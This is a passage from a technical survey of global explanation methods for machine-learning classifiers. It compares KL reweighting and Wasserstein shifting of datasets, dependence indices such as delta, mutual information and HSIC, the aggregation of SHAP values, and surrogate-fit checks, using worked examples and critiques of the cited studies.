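Monteiro and Loubes use Wasserstein distance instead, in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*. Their cost for moving a record is the square of the distance it moves. If record $i$ moves by $m_i$ along the chosen feature and the mean has to rise by $\delta$, the average cost is

$$\frac1n\sum_i m_i^2=\delta^2+\frac1n\sum_i(m_i-\delta)^2 .$$

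The second term is zero only when every record moves by the same amount, so the closest dataset is a uniform shift. The other features stay as they are, because changing them would increase the distance without helping to meet the constraint.

Squaring the distance gives the constraint a unique solution. Making all five applicants 5 years older raises their average age by 5 years, and so does making one of them 25 years older. The average distance is 5 for both changes, so with plain distance the solution would not be unique. The average squared distance is 25 for the first change and 125 for the second.

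After the shift, the applicants are 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65. The classifier still approves two of them, so the share approved stays at 0.40. The table shows the same example at higher averages.

| Required average age | Approved share, reweighting | Approved share, shifting |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 55 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 60 | impossible | 0.80 |

Shifting produces a step function, because the share changes only when an applicant crosses the threshold. Reweighting produces a smooth curve that stops before 60, the age of the oldest applicant. Near that limit, the curve depends on very few records. At an average age of 55, the 60-year-old alone has 66% of the weight.

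Much of the gap between the two columns comes from having only five people. In a large population whose ages follow a normal distribution, exponential reweighting moves the centre of the distribution without changing its spread, just as a uniform shift does. A classifier that used only age would then approve the same share of applicants under both methods. Reweighting would still change the distribution of features correlated with age, while shifting would leave those features unchanged.

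The shifted records are new, so the classifier has to process all of them again. They also have no true labels, so Monteiro and Loubes accept that they cannot compute error rates. But each person has a prediction before and after the shift, and comparing the two shows how many decisions changed. This count can reveal effects that do not show up in the share of people approved. If a shift turns ten approvals into refusals and ten refusals into approvals, the share stays the same even though twenty decisions changed.

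### Moving a quantile instead of the mean

Sometimes a statistic other than the mean is the natural one to change. An economist may expect the median wage to fall from $2,000 to $1,800, or an engineer may want to widen the range of a measurement. In *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2024) find the closest dataset, in squared Wasserstein distance, whose median, 80th percentile or other quantile has a required value.

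To lower the median wage to $1,800, the exact solution moves everybody who earns between $1,800 and $2,000 to exactly $1,800 and leaves all other wages unchanged. Nobody in the altered data then earns an amount between the two figures, so the data provide no information about how the model treats such people. To avoid this gap, Il Idrissi and colleagues require the new quantile function, which gives the value at each percentile, to be a smooth rising curve made of polynomials. As long as the curve rises strictly, everyone keeps their rank on every feature, so the rank correlations between features stay the same.

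This method was tested on a neural network that predicts whether sound waves will put out a fire. The network was trained on data from 15,390 experiments and classified 94.3% of held-out cases correctly. The test moved the 80th percentile of the airflow from 12 metres per second to values between 9.5 and 14.5, and kept the lower part of the distribution fixed. The share of fires that the network predicted would go out rose with the airflow. Individual predictions were sensitive to small changes near 12 metres per second, but stable between 7 and 10 and between 13 and 17.

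Il Idrissi and colleagues object to KL reweighting because it cannot explore regions that the data do not cover. Bachoc and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a classifier is only meant for inputs like those it learned from. A second experiment by Il Idrissi and colleagues supports exploring beyond the data. They trained a neural network to imitate a formula for the highest water level of a river, and it fitted held-out data with an $R^2$ of 99.5%. When they widened the range of riverbed roughness, the maximum water level given by the formula rose steeply, but the network's prediction hardly changed. Reweighting the original records could not have exposed this error, because it occurred at roughness values outside their range.

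The choice of distance matters in finance too, where analysts stress a model by changing the distribution of losses. According to *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* (2021), KL divergence can handle constraints on a quantile of the losses, alone or together with the average loss beyond it, while Wasserstein distance allows constraints on a much wider family of risk measures.

### A feature that the classifier ignores

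Suppose the five applicants also have a second feature, years in work, equal to 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, but the classifier still uses only age. Both methods can raise the average years in work from 20 to 25. Reweighting gives the same weights as before, because years in work is always age minus 20, so the approved share again rises from 0.40 to 0.56. The resulting curve makes years in work look as influential as age. Shifting adds five years of work to each record without changing the ages, so no prediction changes and the approved share stays at 0.40.

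Shifting a feature that a classifier doesn't use can never change its predictions, so if the predictions do change, the classifier must use the feature. A flat curve may mean that the classifier ignores the feature, but it may also mean that no individual crossed a threshold or that the changes cancelled out. With reweighting, neither a flat curve nor a rising one shows whether the classifier uses the feature.

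Shifting the data can create records of people who could not exist. If the average number of years in work is raised by ten, a 20-year-old who has just started work becomes someone who started at the age of ten. Monteiro and Loubes describe their perturbations as realistic and say that they preserve the relationships between features. A uniform shift does preserve correlations, but the 20-year-old's new record is absurd even though age and years in work are perfectly correlated both before and after the shift.

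Such records don't distort the explanation when the classifier ignores the shifted feature. When it uses the feature, its output may depend on how it extrapolates. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a model trained on $X_1$, $X_2$ and their product $X_3=X_1X_2$. Raising $X_1$ to 2 in the record $(1,3,3)$ while holding the other features fixed gives $(2,3,3)$, where $X_3$ is no longer the product of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Every training record satisfied that relationship, so the training data give little guidance on what the model should return.

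Researchers have had much the same argument about Shapley values, where the omitted features can take values that are either independent of the kept features or consistent with them. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes methods that use independent values as true to the model but not the data, and methods that use consistent values as true to the data but not the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent values for almost every purpose, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer consistent values for risk management. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that each choice suits a different purpose.

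If the bank expects to open branches in towns with older residents, those residents will also have worked longer, so reweighting gives the better forecast of how many the classifier will approve. The forecast assumes that older applicants there resemble those already in the data. If the bank wants to know whether the classifier relies on years in work, the reweighted curve is misleading, although every number on it is correct.

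### The covariance constraint

Bachoc and colleagues address the problem of unused features in *Explaining Machine Learning Models using Entropic Variable Projection*, the final version of their paper. They raise the mean of the suspect feature while holding the mean of the correlated feature fixed and forcing the covariance of the two to zero. If the effect disappears, they conclude that the suspect feature was correlated with the output but had no causal influence on it.

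The test used 2,000 simulated records with three normally distributed variables. The output depended on the first and third variables but not on the second, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the first. With ordinary reweighting, raising the mean of the second variable raised the share of positive outputs. With the extra constraints, the curve for the second variable became flat, while the first variable remained influential. For comparison, the variables' Shapley shares of importance were about 0.45, 0.06 and 0.49. The second variable's small positive share does not show whether it had any influence of its own.

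The result is weaker evidence than it seems. The outputs in the simulation were true labels generated by a formula, so the experiment did not explain a trained classifier. The curve was also flat because the first variable's mean was held at zero, not because of the covariance constraint. When KL reweighting gives normally distributed variables a new set of required means, it shifts their joint distribution without changing its shape. Holding the first variable's mean at zero therefore keeps its whole distribution the same, so the share of positive outputs doesn't change whatever the covariance is.

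With other distributions, even both constraints together can fail. Suppose a dataset contains ten people aged 20, ten aged 40 and ten aged 60, and a classifier gives a discount to the youngest and oldest groups. Eight of the 20-year-olds, two of the 40-year-olds and eight of the 60-year-olds have a travel pass, which the classifier does not use. Age and pass-holding have zero covariance because the pass is equally common in the youngest and oldest groups. Reweighting the data to raise the share of pass-holders from 60% to 80% leaves the average age at 40 and the covariance at zero, so it meets every constraint. But the share of people who get the discount rises from 67% to 78%. This can happen because zero covariance rules out only a straight-line relation, and the relation between age and pass-holding is U-shaped.

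The constraint also requires records that break the correlation. In the example of the five applicants, years in work always equals age minus 20, so the covariance reaches zero only if all the weight is on one person. A real dataset usually has some exceptions, such as a 50-year-old who has just started work, but the explanation may then depend on a handful of them. The simulation had only one correlated pair. With 14 features, ruling out one of them as an influence could take 13 covariance constraints at once.

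### Experiments on the Adult Income data

Both groups tested their methods on Adult Income, a public dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. To compare features measured in different units, they used a common scale, $\tau$. The feature's mean equals its original 5th percentile at $\tau=-1$, its original mean at $\tau=0$, and its original 95th percentile at $\tau=1$. Each curve has 21 points along this scale.

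Bachoc and colleagues trained a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a random forest on 80% of about 32,000 records with 14 features. They reweighted the remaining 6,400 records to study five numerical features. More years of education, in particular, led to a larger share of high-income predictions. The share also rose with age among younger populations. Raising average education or weekly hours made all three models less accurate, and hours had the larger effect. They suggest that long hours are common among high earners but do not guarantee a high income.

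They conclude from the upward curve that age has a positive effect on income. The method alone does not support this, since older people in the data may also differ in education, marital status and much else. The 2018 version also states that the effect of age levels off at an average age of about 34, at $\tau=0.25$, a remark the final version omits. This cannot be right, because a positive $\tau$ means an average above the original 38.6.

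Monteiro and Loubes used a version of the dataset with 48,842 records and 37 features, again with a fifth held out. They trained gradient boosting, a decision tree, linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes, then shifted the held-out records. The share of predicted high incomes rose with education, and with average age until about 50. For naive Bayes, the most influential feature was capital gain, the profit from selling assets. Shifting age or education far enough in either direction changed nearly 10% of the individual predictions.

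The capital gain result deserves some caution because most people in this dataset have no capital gain. A uniform shift upwards therefore gives everybody a gain, and a shift downwards gives most people a negative one. Shifting a yes-or-no feature also produces impossible values, as the noise in Geo-SMILE does. Reweighting avoids both problems because it would leave everyone's values unchanged and count people with large gains more heavily.

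Monteiro and Loubes also compared the two methods on an XGBoost model and 9,769 test records. Education was the most influential feature under both. For weekly hours, both curves rose, but the reweighted one rose more. This could be because people who work long hours have other features that the model associates with high incomes, which only reweighting takes into account.

For age, the reweighted curve kept rising, while the shifted one peaked around middle age, which Monteiro and Loubes call a more realistic explanation. Incomes may well peak in middle age, but that does not show which curve describes the model better. Both curves can be correct, because they describe the model's decisions on two different populations.

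Other importance measures ranked the same model's features differently again. SHAP values averaged over the dataset put marital status first, and a count of how often each feature appears in the model's trees put age first. Monteiro and Loubes consider the projections more reasonable, but have no known correct answer to check them against.

They also found that an altered dataset can make a classifier look fairer than it is. They computed disparate impact, the rate of predicted high incomes among women divided by the rate among men, so that 1 means equal rates. Adding the same amount to everyone's capital gain raised this ratio. A company could therefore pass a fairness audit by submitting a suitably shifted sample, without changing the classifier.

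One limitation they describe is that a shift would compromise the analysis of models whose inputs require standardising, so they avoided such models. Standardising means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If someone recomputes these values from the shifted data, standardising removes the shift. Keeping the mean and standard deviation from the training data would prevent this.

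### Images

For images, each pixel can serve as a feature. Bachoc and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and reweighted 10,000 test images to make each of the 784 pixels brighter or darker on average. They then mapped how much each pixel's shift changed the share of images the network assigned to each digit. The analysis took 9 seconds, whereas averaging explanations over the test images of the digit 7 took 7 hours with LIME and 10 hours with SHAP.

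The method is fast because it never queries the network on a new image, but this limits what the maps can show. Neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together, so a pixel that the network ignores can receive a high score because of its neighbours. The digits also sit inside an empty margin, and reweighting cannot brighten a pixel that is black in every image. Bachoc and colleagues take the blank edges of their maps as a sign that the outer pixels have no impact on the predictions, but the edges would be blank even if the network responded strongly to a mark in the margin.

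Monteiro and Loubes altered the average brightness of whole images instead. To reach a given brightness while keeping the dataset as close as possible to the original in squared Wasserstein distance, they added the same amount to every pixel, much like a change in lighting. They applied this to Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing, and tested a network with 91% accuracy. The strongest brightening changed almost 20% of the predicted labels, while darkening had little effect. As the images became brighter, the network predicted fewer sandals and sneakers and more ankle boots and bags. Monteiro and Loubes attribute the rise in bag predictions to the bags' handles becoming clearer. Their measure can't confirm this, because it counts every image the network labels as a bag, including any mislabeled shirts or shoes.

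### How much data reweighting needs

A dataset is only a sample from a larger population, so the reweighted sample differs from the population reweighted in the same way. Bachoc and colleagues prove a bound on this difference. For $n$ independent records with $p$ features, and under conditions such as bounded data, the Wasserstein distance between the two reweighted distributions shrinks at least as fast as

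$$n^{-1/(p+2)} .$$

The 2 accounts for the prediction and true label in each record. With the 14 features of the Adult Income data, the bound shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/16}$, so halving it takes $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, times as much data. For the 784 pixels of MNIST, it would take $2^{786}$ times as much.

The method is more practical than these figures imply, because the bound covers the joint distribution of all the features, which isn't needed to draw the curves. Each point on a curve is a weighted average of predictions, and the weights depend on the sample only through $\xi$ and the total they must add up to. The proof shows that the error in $\xi$ shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, regardless of the number of features. The error in the approved share shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes only four times as much data.

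The size of the change matters more in practice. When the weights vary a lot, the average depends mainly on the few records with large weights. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is 5 for five equal weights. In the example of the five applicants, it falls to 4.4 when the average age is 45 and to 2.0 when it is 55. For a normally distributed feature, raising the mean to the 95th percentile divides the effective sample size by about 15. A shift that large would reduce the effective sample size of the 6,400 test records in the Adult Income experiment to about 430.

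## How local and global explanations relate

Reweighting or shifting a dataset produces a global explanation directly. Another approach is to explain many predictions one at a time and combine the results. Whether this gives a sound global explanation depends on what the local scores measure and how they are combined.

Suppose a classifier uses only one feature, which half of the records have. Its predicted probability of "yes" is 0.9 for records with the feature and 0.1 for the others, so the average is 0.5. Knowing whether a record has the feature raises the probability by 0.4 for half of the records and lowers it by 0.4 for the rest. These signed shifts average to 0, even though the classifier uses nothing else. This happens for every feature of every classifier, because the weighted average of the probabilities for a feature's values is the overall probability. Total variation distance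 measures only the size of each shift, so its average here is 0.4.

### Dependence indices

That average is an example of a dependence index, which measures how strongly a feature is associated with the output:

$$\xi_i=\mathbb E_{v}\bigl[D\bigl(P_Y,\;P_{Y\mid x_i=v}\bigr)\bigr] .$$

$P_Y$ is the distribution of the output over the whole population, and $P_{Y\mid x_i=v}$ is its distribution among records where feature $i$ has the value $v$. The index for feature $i$ is the statistical distance $D$ between these two distributions, averaged over the feature's values. In *gsaot*, Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025) call the distance at a single value the local separation, and plotting it shows which values matter most. These indices come from global sensitivity analysis, which studies how the inputs of a model, such as a climate simulation, affect its results.

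Da Veiga (2013), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, shows that different distances lead to several well-known indices. Total variation gives delta, which Borgonovo proposed in 2007 and which is 0.4 in the example. (Da Veiga's formula leaves out the factor of one half, which would make it 0.8.) KL divergence gives the mutual information between the feature and the output:

$$I(X_i;Y)=\mathbb E_{v}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{Y\mid x_i=v},\;P_Y\bigr)\bigr] .$$

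Each value of the feature gives a KL divergence of $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, so the average, which is the mutual information, is about 0.37 nats. Swapping the arguments of KL would give an average of 0.51. For two equally likely classes, delta cannot exceed 0.5 and mutual information cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The feature therefore reaches 80% of the maximum delta but 53% of the maximum mutual information.

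In *Explaining classifiers with measures of statistical association*, Borgonovo, Ghidini and colleagues (2023) adapt these indices to classes with no natural order by comparing class probabilities instead of cumulative distributions. They prove that the index is zero only if the feature and the label are independent, provided $D$ is zero only between identical distributions. They also suggest computing the index with the true labels and again with the classifier's predictions, to see whether the classifier has captured the associations in the data.

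The two values can differ even for the best possible classifier. Suppose half the records have the feature, and the true label is "yes" for 90% of those records and 10% of the others. The mutual information between the feature and the true label is then 0.37 nats. The most accurate classifier predicts "yes" exactly when the feature is present, so the mutual information between the feature and the predicted label is 0.69 nats.

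*Convexity and measures of statistical association* (Borgonovo, Figalli and colleagues, 2025) studies which distances give indices with sensible properties. It shows that if $D$ is convex in its second argument, more detailed information about a record can never lower the index. An exact age therefore scores at least as high as an age group. In a fixed dataset, a unique record number gets the highest possible score even if the classifier never uses it, because it identifies the record and therefore the output.

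Recent indices use optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance. Chiani and colleagues average the cost of transporting the overall output distribution to the output distribution for each value of a feature, then divide by the average cost between two independently drawn outputs. The index is 0 if the feature and the output are independent and 1 if the feature determines the output. With squared Euclidean distance as the cost, the index splits into the effects on the output's mean, on its variances and covariances, and on the rest of its shape, which is useful for models with several numerical outputs. For unordered classes with the same transport cost between any two, however, the index is just delta divided by its maximum, so it equals 0.8 in the example.

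Fort, Klein and Lagnoux (2020), in *Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces*, had already defined Wasserstein-based indices for models that return a distribution for each input. A classifier also returns a distribution, but these indices use cumulative distributions, which require ordered classes.

Once every record has an output, estimating an index takes no further queries. Chiani and colleagues divide the feature's range into bins and compare the outputs in each bin with the outputs overall. Because a distance cannot be negative, chance differences between bins do not cancel out. With two equally likely classes and 20 records per bin, a feature unrelated to the output would have an average delta of about 0.09. *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture* (2026), which applies optimal-transport indices to climate policy, also computes the index of a dummy variable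 independent of the output, as a baseline for judging the scores of real inputs.

### Association is not use

A dependence index can be high for a feature that the classifier doesn't use. In the previous section's example of five loan applicants, the classifier used only age, but age and years in work both have a delta of 0.48. This is the maximum for a classifier that approves two applicants out of five.

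In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by training a second model that generates inputs from a few independent factors, such as the colour and shape of an object. They note that mutual information generally measures correlation, but the independence of the factors lets them interpret it as causal influence within their model. Varying a factor shows its effect across the dataset, and the factor's value for a single input helps explain the classifier's prediction for it. The method provides both global and local explanations. However, it needs the classifier's gradients, so it isn't a black-box method in the sense used here.

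A dependence index can also be zero for a feature that affects every prediction. This happens with exclusive-or, the rule DFAX failed on, which outputs "yes" when exactly one of A and B is present. If A and B are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then A and the output are statistically independent, so the index is correctly zero. But replacing A with a random bit changes the probability of "yes" from 0 or 1 to 0.5 in every record.

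The table compares the measures for the single feature described above and for either bit in the exclusive-or. Here, "removing" a feature means averaging the prediction over that feature's possible values.

| Measure | Single feature (0.9 or 0.1) | Either bit of exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed shift when removed | 0 | 0 |
| Average total variation shift when removed | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average absolute Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.25 |
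| Delta | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mutual information, in nats | 0.37 | 0 |

A dependence index averages local comparisons, each of which reveals one feature and averages over the others. Output-shift attribution instead removes one feature and keeps the others. For exclusive-or, one bit gives no information about the output by itself, but determines it once the other bit is known. Each bit's Shapley value is 0.25 because it averages over these two cases.

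Computing the index for A and B together solves this problem, since the two bits determine the output and their joint delta is 0.5. But with 49 features there are 1,176 pairs to check, and detecting an exclusive-or of three bits would require checking groups of three, of which there are 18,424.

### A global index for one image

Dependence indices can also explain a single prediction if the population consists of altered versions of one input. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, do this with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Da Veiga had proposed as a sensitivity index. HSIC uses two kernels, $k$ and $l$, which measure how similar two feature values or two outputs are:

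$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)={}&\mathbb E[k(X,X')\,l(Y,Y')]+\mathbb E[k(X,X')]\,\mathbb E[l(Y,Y')]\\&-2\,\mathbb E_{X,Y}\bigl[\mathbb E_{X'}[k(X,X')]\;\mathbb E_{Y'}[l(Y,Y')]\bigr] .\end{aligned}$$

$(X',Y')$ is an independent copy of $(X,Y)$. HSIC is a squared distance between the actual joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the one they would have if independent. If each kernel is 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise, HSIC is the sum of the squared differences between these two sets of probabilities. In the single-feature example, the four joint probabilities are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and independence would make each 0.25. Each differs by 0.2, so HSIC is $4\times0.2^2=0.16$.

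Novello and colleagues divide an image into a 7-by-7 grid and create random masks that keep each patch or turn it black with equal probability. They run the classifier on each masked image, then compute the HSIC between each patch's mask entry and the output. A patch scores highly if the outputs are distributed differently when it is kept than when it is blacked out. LIME's coefficient with equal weights compares only the average outputs in these two cases, so it would miss a patch that changed only the spread of the outputs. However, its sign shows whether keeping a patch raises or lowers the average output, which HSIC can't show because, like any distance, it is never negative.

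The method needs far fewer queries than Sobol indices, a common variance-based alternative. With 49 patches, Novello and colleagues estimate that it needs 51 times fewer for the same order of error. For a ResNet50 network, the faster version of their method took about 1 second per image, compared with 6.5 for LIME and 8.4 for RISE, which also uses random masks. On 1,000 images and four networks, HSIC was the best black-box method when the test deleted the highest-scoring regions first. RISE was best when the test added them back to a blank image, possibly because its maps are more spread out.

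HSIC scores for single inputs also miss exclusive-or effects. Novello and colleagues give an example with three inputs, where the output is 1 if the first is low and exactly one of the other two is high. The second and third inputs each have an HSIC of zero. To measure their joint effect, Novello and colleagues choose a kernel for which subtracting the individual scores from the pair's score leaves only the interaction. In one photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They selected this photograph to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often such interactions occur.

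### Averaging SHAP values

A common way to build a global explanation is to average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard features with low averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this is unsafe, because the average can be exactly zero for a feature that changes the output on real data.

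The cause is SHAP's usual shortcut for filling in missing features, which creates combinations that never occur in the data. Suppose three clinics each supply a third of the photographs. Clinics A and B have old cameras and clinic C has new ones. The classifier uses the clinic and the camera type to return these probabilities of "malignant":

| Clinic | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 (never occurs) |
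| B | 0.6 | 0.0 (never occurs) |
| C | 0.5 (never occurs) | 0.5 |

For a photograph from clinic A, the average prediction before any feature is known is 0.5. Adding the clinic first raises it to 0.6, because SHAP pairs clinic A with a new camera a third of the time. Adding the clinic after the camera lowers the prediction from 0.5 to 0.4. The two effects cancel, so the clinic's SHAP value is 0. It is also 0 for clinics B and C, so the average absolute value is 0. The camera's SHAP values are −0.1 for clinic A and 0.1 for clinic B, although both clinics use the same type of camera.

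On the same data, delta is 0.067 for the clinic and 0 for the camera, while the average absolute SHAP values are 0 for the clinic and 0.067 for the camera. For these real records, delta is the better guide, because the clinic is enough to determine every prediction.

To address this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the dataset separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. This adds the missing combinations and, in the example, gives the clinic a positive score. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values the features can take, the classifier's output does not depend on that feature for any of them. They also prove that a low average justifies discarding the feature when Kernel SHAP computes the values, no matter how poorly it approximates the true Shapley values. However, the score now depends partly on records that don't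 exist, so a feature may score highly only because of how the classifier treats impossible inputs.

### Local and global as a matter of degree

A method that gives the same explanation for every input is fully global, while others vary their explanations to different extents. Hill and colleagues measure this variation with Wasserstein Globalness, which they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025. They collect a method's explanations for a dataset, treat each as a list of feature scores, and measure how far their distribution is from an even spread:

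$$G_p(\mu)=W_p(\bar\mu,U)=\min_{\pi}\Bigl(\mathbb E_{(a,b)\sim\pi}\bigl[d(a,b)^p\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/p} .$$

$\mu$ is the distribution of the explanations, and $\bar\mu$ is the same distribution after subtracting the average explanation. $U$ is the uniform distribution over a ball whose radius $k$ is the length of the longest explanation from any of the compared methods. The transport plan $\pi$ pairs explanations $a$ with points $b$ in the ball, and $d$ is the distance between them. The experiments use $p=2$. Dividing by the value for a constant explanation makes the score 0 for an even spread and 1 for a constant explanation. For methods that only select features, $U$ is uniform over all possible selections, $d$ counts the features on which two selections differ, and the explanations are not centred.

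Hill and colleagues require six properties of any such measure:

1. It is never negative.
2. It is continuous, so a small change to the distribution of explanations changes it only slightly.
3. It is convex, so a mixture of two sets of explanations never scores higher than the weighted average of their scores.
4. It is zero exactly when the centred explanations are spread evenly.
5. It is highest for a method that always gives the same explanation.
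6. It stays the same under changes that preserve all distances between explanations, such as a reflection, but can change when those distances change.

Entropy and KL divergence fail the last requirement because they depend only on how often each explanation occurs. Suppose one method selects feature 1 for 70% of inputs and features 1 and 2 together for the rest, while another selects feature 1 for 70% of inputs and feature 2 for the rest. The first method's explanations are closer together, but both methods have the same entropy and the same KL divergence from a uniform distribution. Wasserstein Globalness with $p=1$ is 0.7 for the first method and 0.5 for the second.

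The score does not always separate such cases. If both methods split their inputs evenly between two selections, half the probability has to move by one feature in each case, so both score 0.5. Yet Hill and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that the closer pair of selections should count as more global.

Centring can also make two opposite explanations count as more global than a single constant one. Suppose there are two features, and a method gives the scores $(k,0)$ for half of the inputs and $(-k,0)$ for the other half. With $p=2$, these explanations are about $0.81k$ from the uniform distribution, while a constant explanation is $0.71k$ away. The normalised score is therefore 1.14, which contradicts both convexity and the requirement that a constant explanation should score highest. The proof does not account for the difference between centring a mixture and centring each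 of its parts.

In the experiments, the measure mostly worked as intended. Hill and colleagues tested explanation methods on two tabular datasets and three image datasets. Most used the network's gradients, and some averaged their explanations over noisy copies of the input. More noise generally made the explanations more alike and raised the score. When the researchers added images from more classes, the explanations usually became more varied and the score fell. SAGE, which gives one set of Shapley-based importance values for the whole dataset, always scored 1.

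Another test used a synthetic dataset with two clusters of points, in which a different feature separated the classes in each cluster. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, identified the relevant feature most accurately, and its globalness was closest to that of the correct explanations. SAGE did poorly because it gives one explanation for the whole dataset, and no single explanation was right for both clusters.

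The definition of globalness does not include the classifier's output, so globalness cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. A method that always highlighted the top-left corner of an image would have a globalness score of 1 for any classifier. Hill and colleagues therefore use globalness to choose between methods that do about equally well on tests of faithfulness. On MNIST, for example, four methods scored between 98.1 and 98.2 on a test that restores the most important pixels first. Hill and colleagues recommend the most global of the four, reasoning that a simpler explanation is better if it performs equally well.

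This principle can favour the wrong method when an important feature is rare. Suppose a classifier relies on the ruler in the 2% of photographs that contain one, and on the lesion in all the others. A method that always highlights the lesion would be right for 98% of the photographs, so its average faithfulness score could be almost as high as that of a method that is always right. The principle would then favour the method that always highlights the lesion, because it is more global, even though it never reveals the classifier's reliance on rulers.

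## Surrogate fit and repeatability

Two common checks on an explanation don't require knowing the correct one. The first measures how closely the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs, and the second measures whether the explanation stays the same when someone runs the method again. Either check can expose a bad explanation, but an explanation can pass both and still be false.

### Measuring the fit

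Researchers usually report surrogate fidelity as a weighted $R^2$, which compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of a constant prediction:

$$R_w^2=1-\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\bigl(y_j-g(z'_j)\bigr)^2}{\sum_j w_j\,\bigl(y_j-\bar y_w\bigr)^2} .$$

Here $y_j$ is the black box's output for mask $z'_j$, $g(z'_j)$ is the surrogate's prediction, $w_j$ is the locality weight and $\bar y_w$ is the weighted average output. A score of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average.

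For the two-part photograph of a lesion and a ruler, LIME's surrogate has a weighted $R^2$ of 0.94, although it cannot represent the interaction between the parts. The score is high because the ruler accounts for most of the variation in the outputs, and the surrogate estimates the ruler's effect roughly correctly.

For SHAP, the nearest equivalent is to check that the scores and the base value add up to the prediction. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, computed 3,240 SHAP explanations, and every one added up apart from rounding error. SHAP's regression forces the sum to be right even when the individual scores are poor, so this check doesn't measure their quality.

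### Why the fit needs new masks

A surrogate with enough coefficients can fit any set of outputs, even random ones. If an input has $K$ parts and a linear surrogate is fitted to $N$ equally weighted masks, pure noise gives an average $R^2$ of $K/(N-1)$ on those masks. In the point-cloud experiment with 1,024 clusters and 1,000 masks, a linear fit without a penalty could have reproduced every output exactly, yet neither LIME nor SMILE found the important parts of the aeroplane. A fair test therefore requires fitting the surrogate on some masks and measuring $R^2$ on others.

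gSMILE's scores show why this matters. Dehghani calculates $R^2$ on the same perturbed prompts that the surrogate was fitted to. For "What is the meaning of life?", it was about 0.7 with 32 perturbed prompts for all three language models tested, but between 0.24 and 0.43 with 256. With six words and 32 prompts, pure noise would score 0.19. Uneven weights make the problem worse. If ten of the prompts shared all the weight equally, noise would score 0.67.

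Dehghani also reports an adjusted $R^2$, which corrects for the number of words and prompts but not for uneven weights. It fell in the same way, from about 0.64 to between 0.22 and 0.41. Dehghani suggests that too many perturbations may dilute interpretability. A simpler explanation is that the scores from 32 prompts were too high.

Ahmadi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with point clouds. The adjusted $R^2$ generally fell as they added masks, but the maps varied until they used at least 750, so the score tended to be higher when the maps were still unstable.

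### Geo-SMILE's fit

*Geo-SMILE* uses held-out masks, assigning 60% of each branch's 4,000 masks to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. It splits them by distinct mask. This is important in Seattle, where eight features allow only 256 different masks and each appears about 16 times. A random split of the 4,000 draws would have put copies of the same mask in both the training and test sets.

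The table gives the weighted $R^2$ on the test masks, with and without the Wasserstein weights in the fit.

| City and branch | Coefficients | Fitted with weights | Fitted without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, features | 30 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Hull, location | 168 | 0.906 | 0.907 |
| Seattle, features | 8 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| Seattle, location | 100 | 0.842 | 0.835 |
| Chicago, features | 9 | 0.940 | 0.936 |
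| Chicago, location | 160 | 0.844 | 0.841 |

These fits are good, but the statistical distance contributes almost nothing to them. The largest gain from the weights is 0.007. The number of masks matters more. In Hull's location branch, the score rose from 0.831 with 1,000 masks to 0.906 with 4,000, then fell to 0.889 with 10,000.

The choice of model may also have helped Hull's scores. The researchers screened ten candidate models, partly on accuracy and partly on how well a linear surrogate could fit them. Linear surrogates could not capture how two of the neural networks responded to the features. Because the screening favoured models that linear surrogates fit well, Hull's scores may not carry over to a model chosen for other reasons. The screening for fit probably had little effect on the final choice, because XGBoost, the chosen model, was also among the four most accurate candidates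 and those two networks were among the three least accurate. The models for Seattle and Chicago came from earlier studies.

### What the surrogate has to fit

SMILE and *Geo-SMILE* fit averages of the model's predictions, which are easier to match than single predictions. Suppose the average predictions of different clouds have a variance of 4, and the predictions within each cloud have a variance of 1. A surrogate with an $R^2$ of 0.9 against the averages has a mean squared error of 0.4. Against individual queries, the total variance is 5 and the mean squared error is 1.4, so the same surrogate has an $R^2$ of

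$$1-\frac{0.4+1}{4+1}=0.72 .$$

Even a surrogate that matched every average would score only 0.8 against individual queries. Comparing SMILE's score on averages with LIME's score on individual queries would therefore favour SMILE even if both had the same coefficients.

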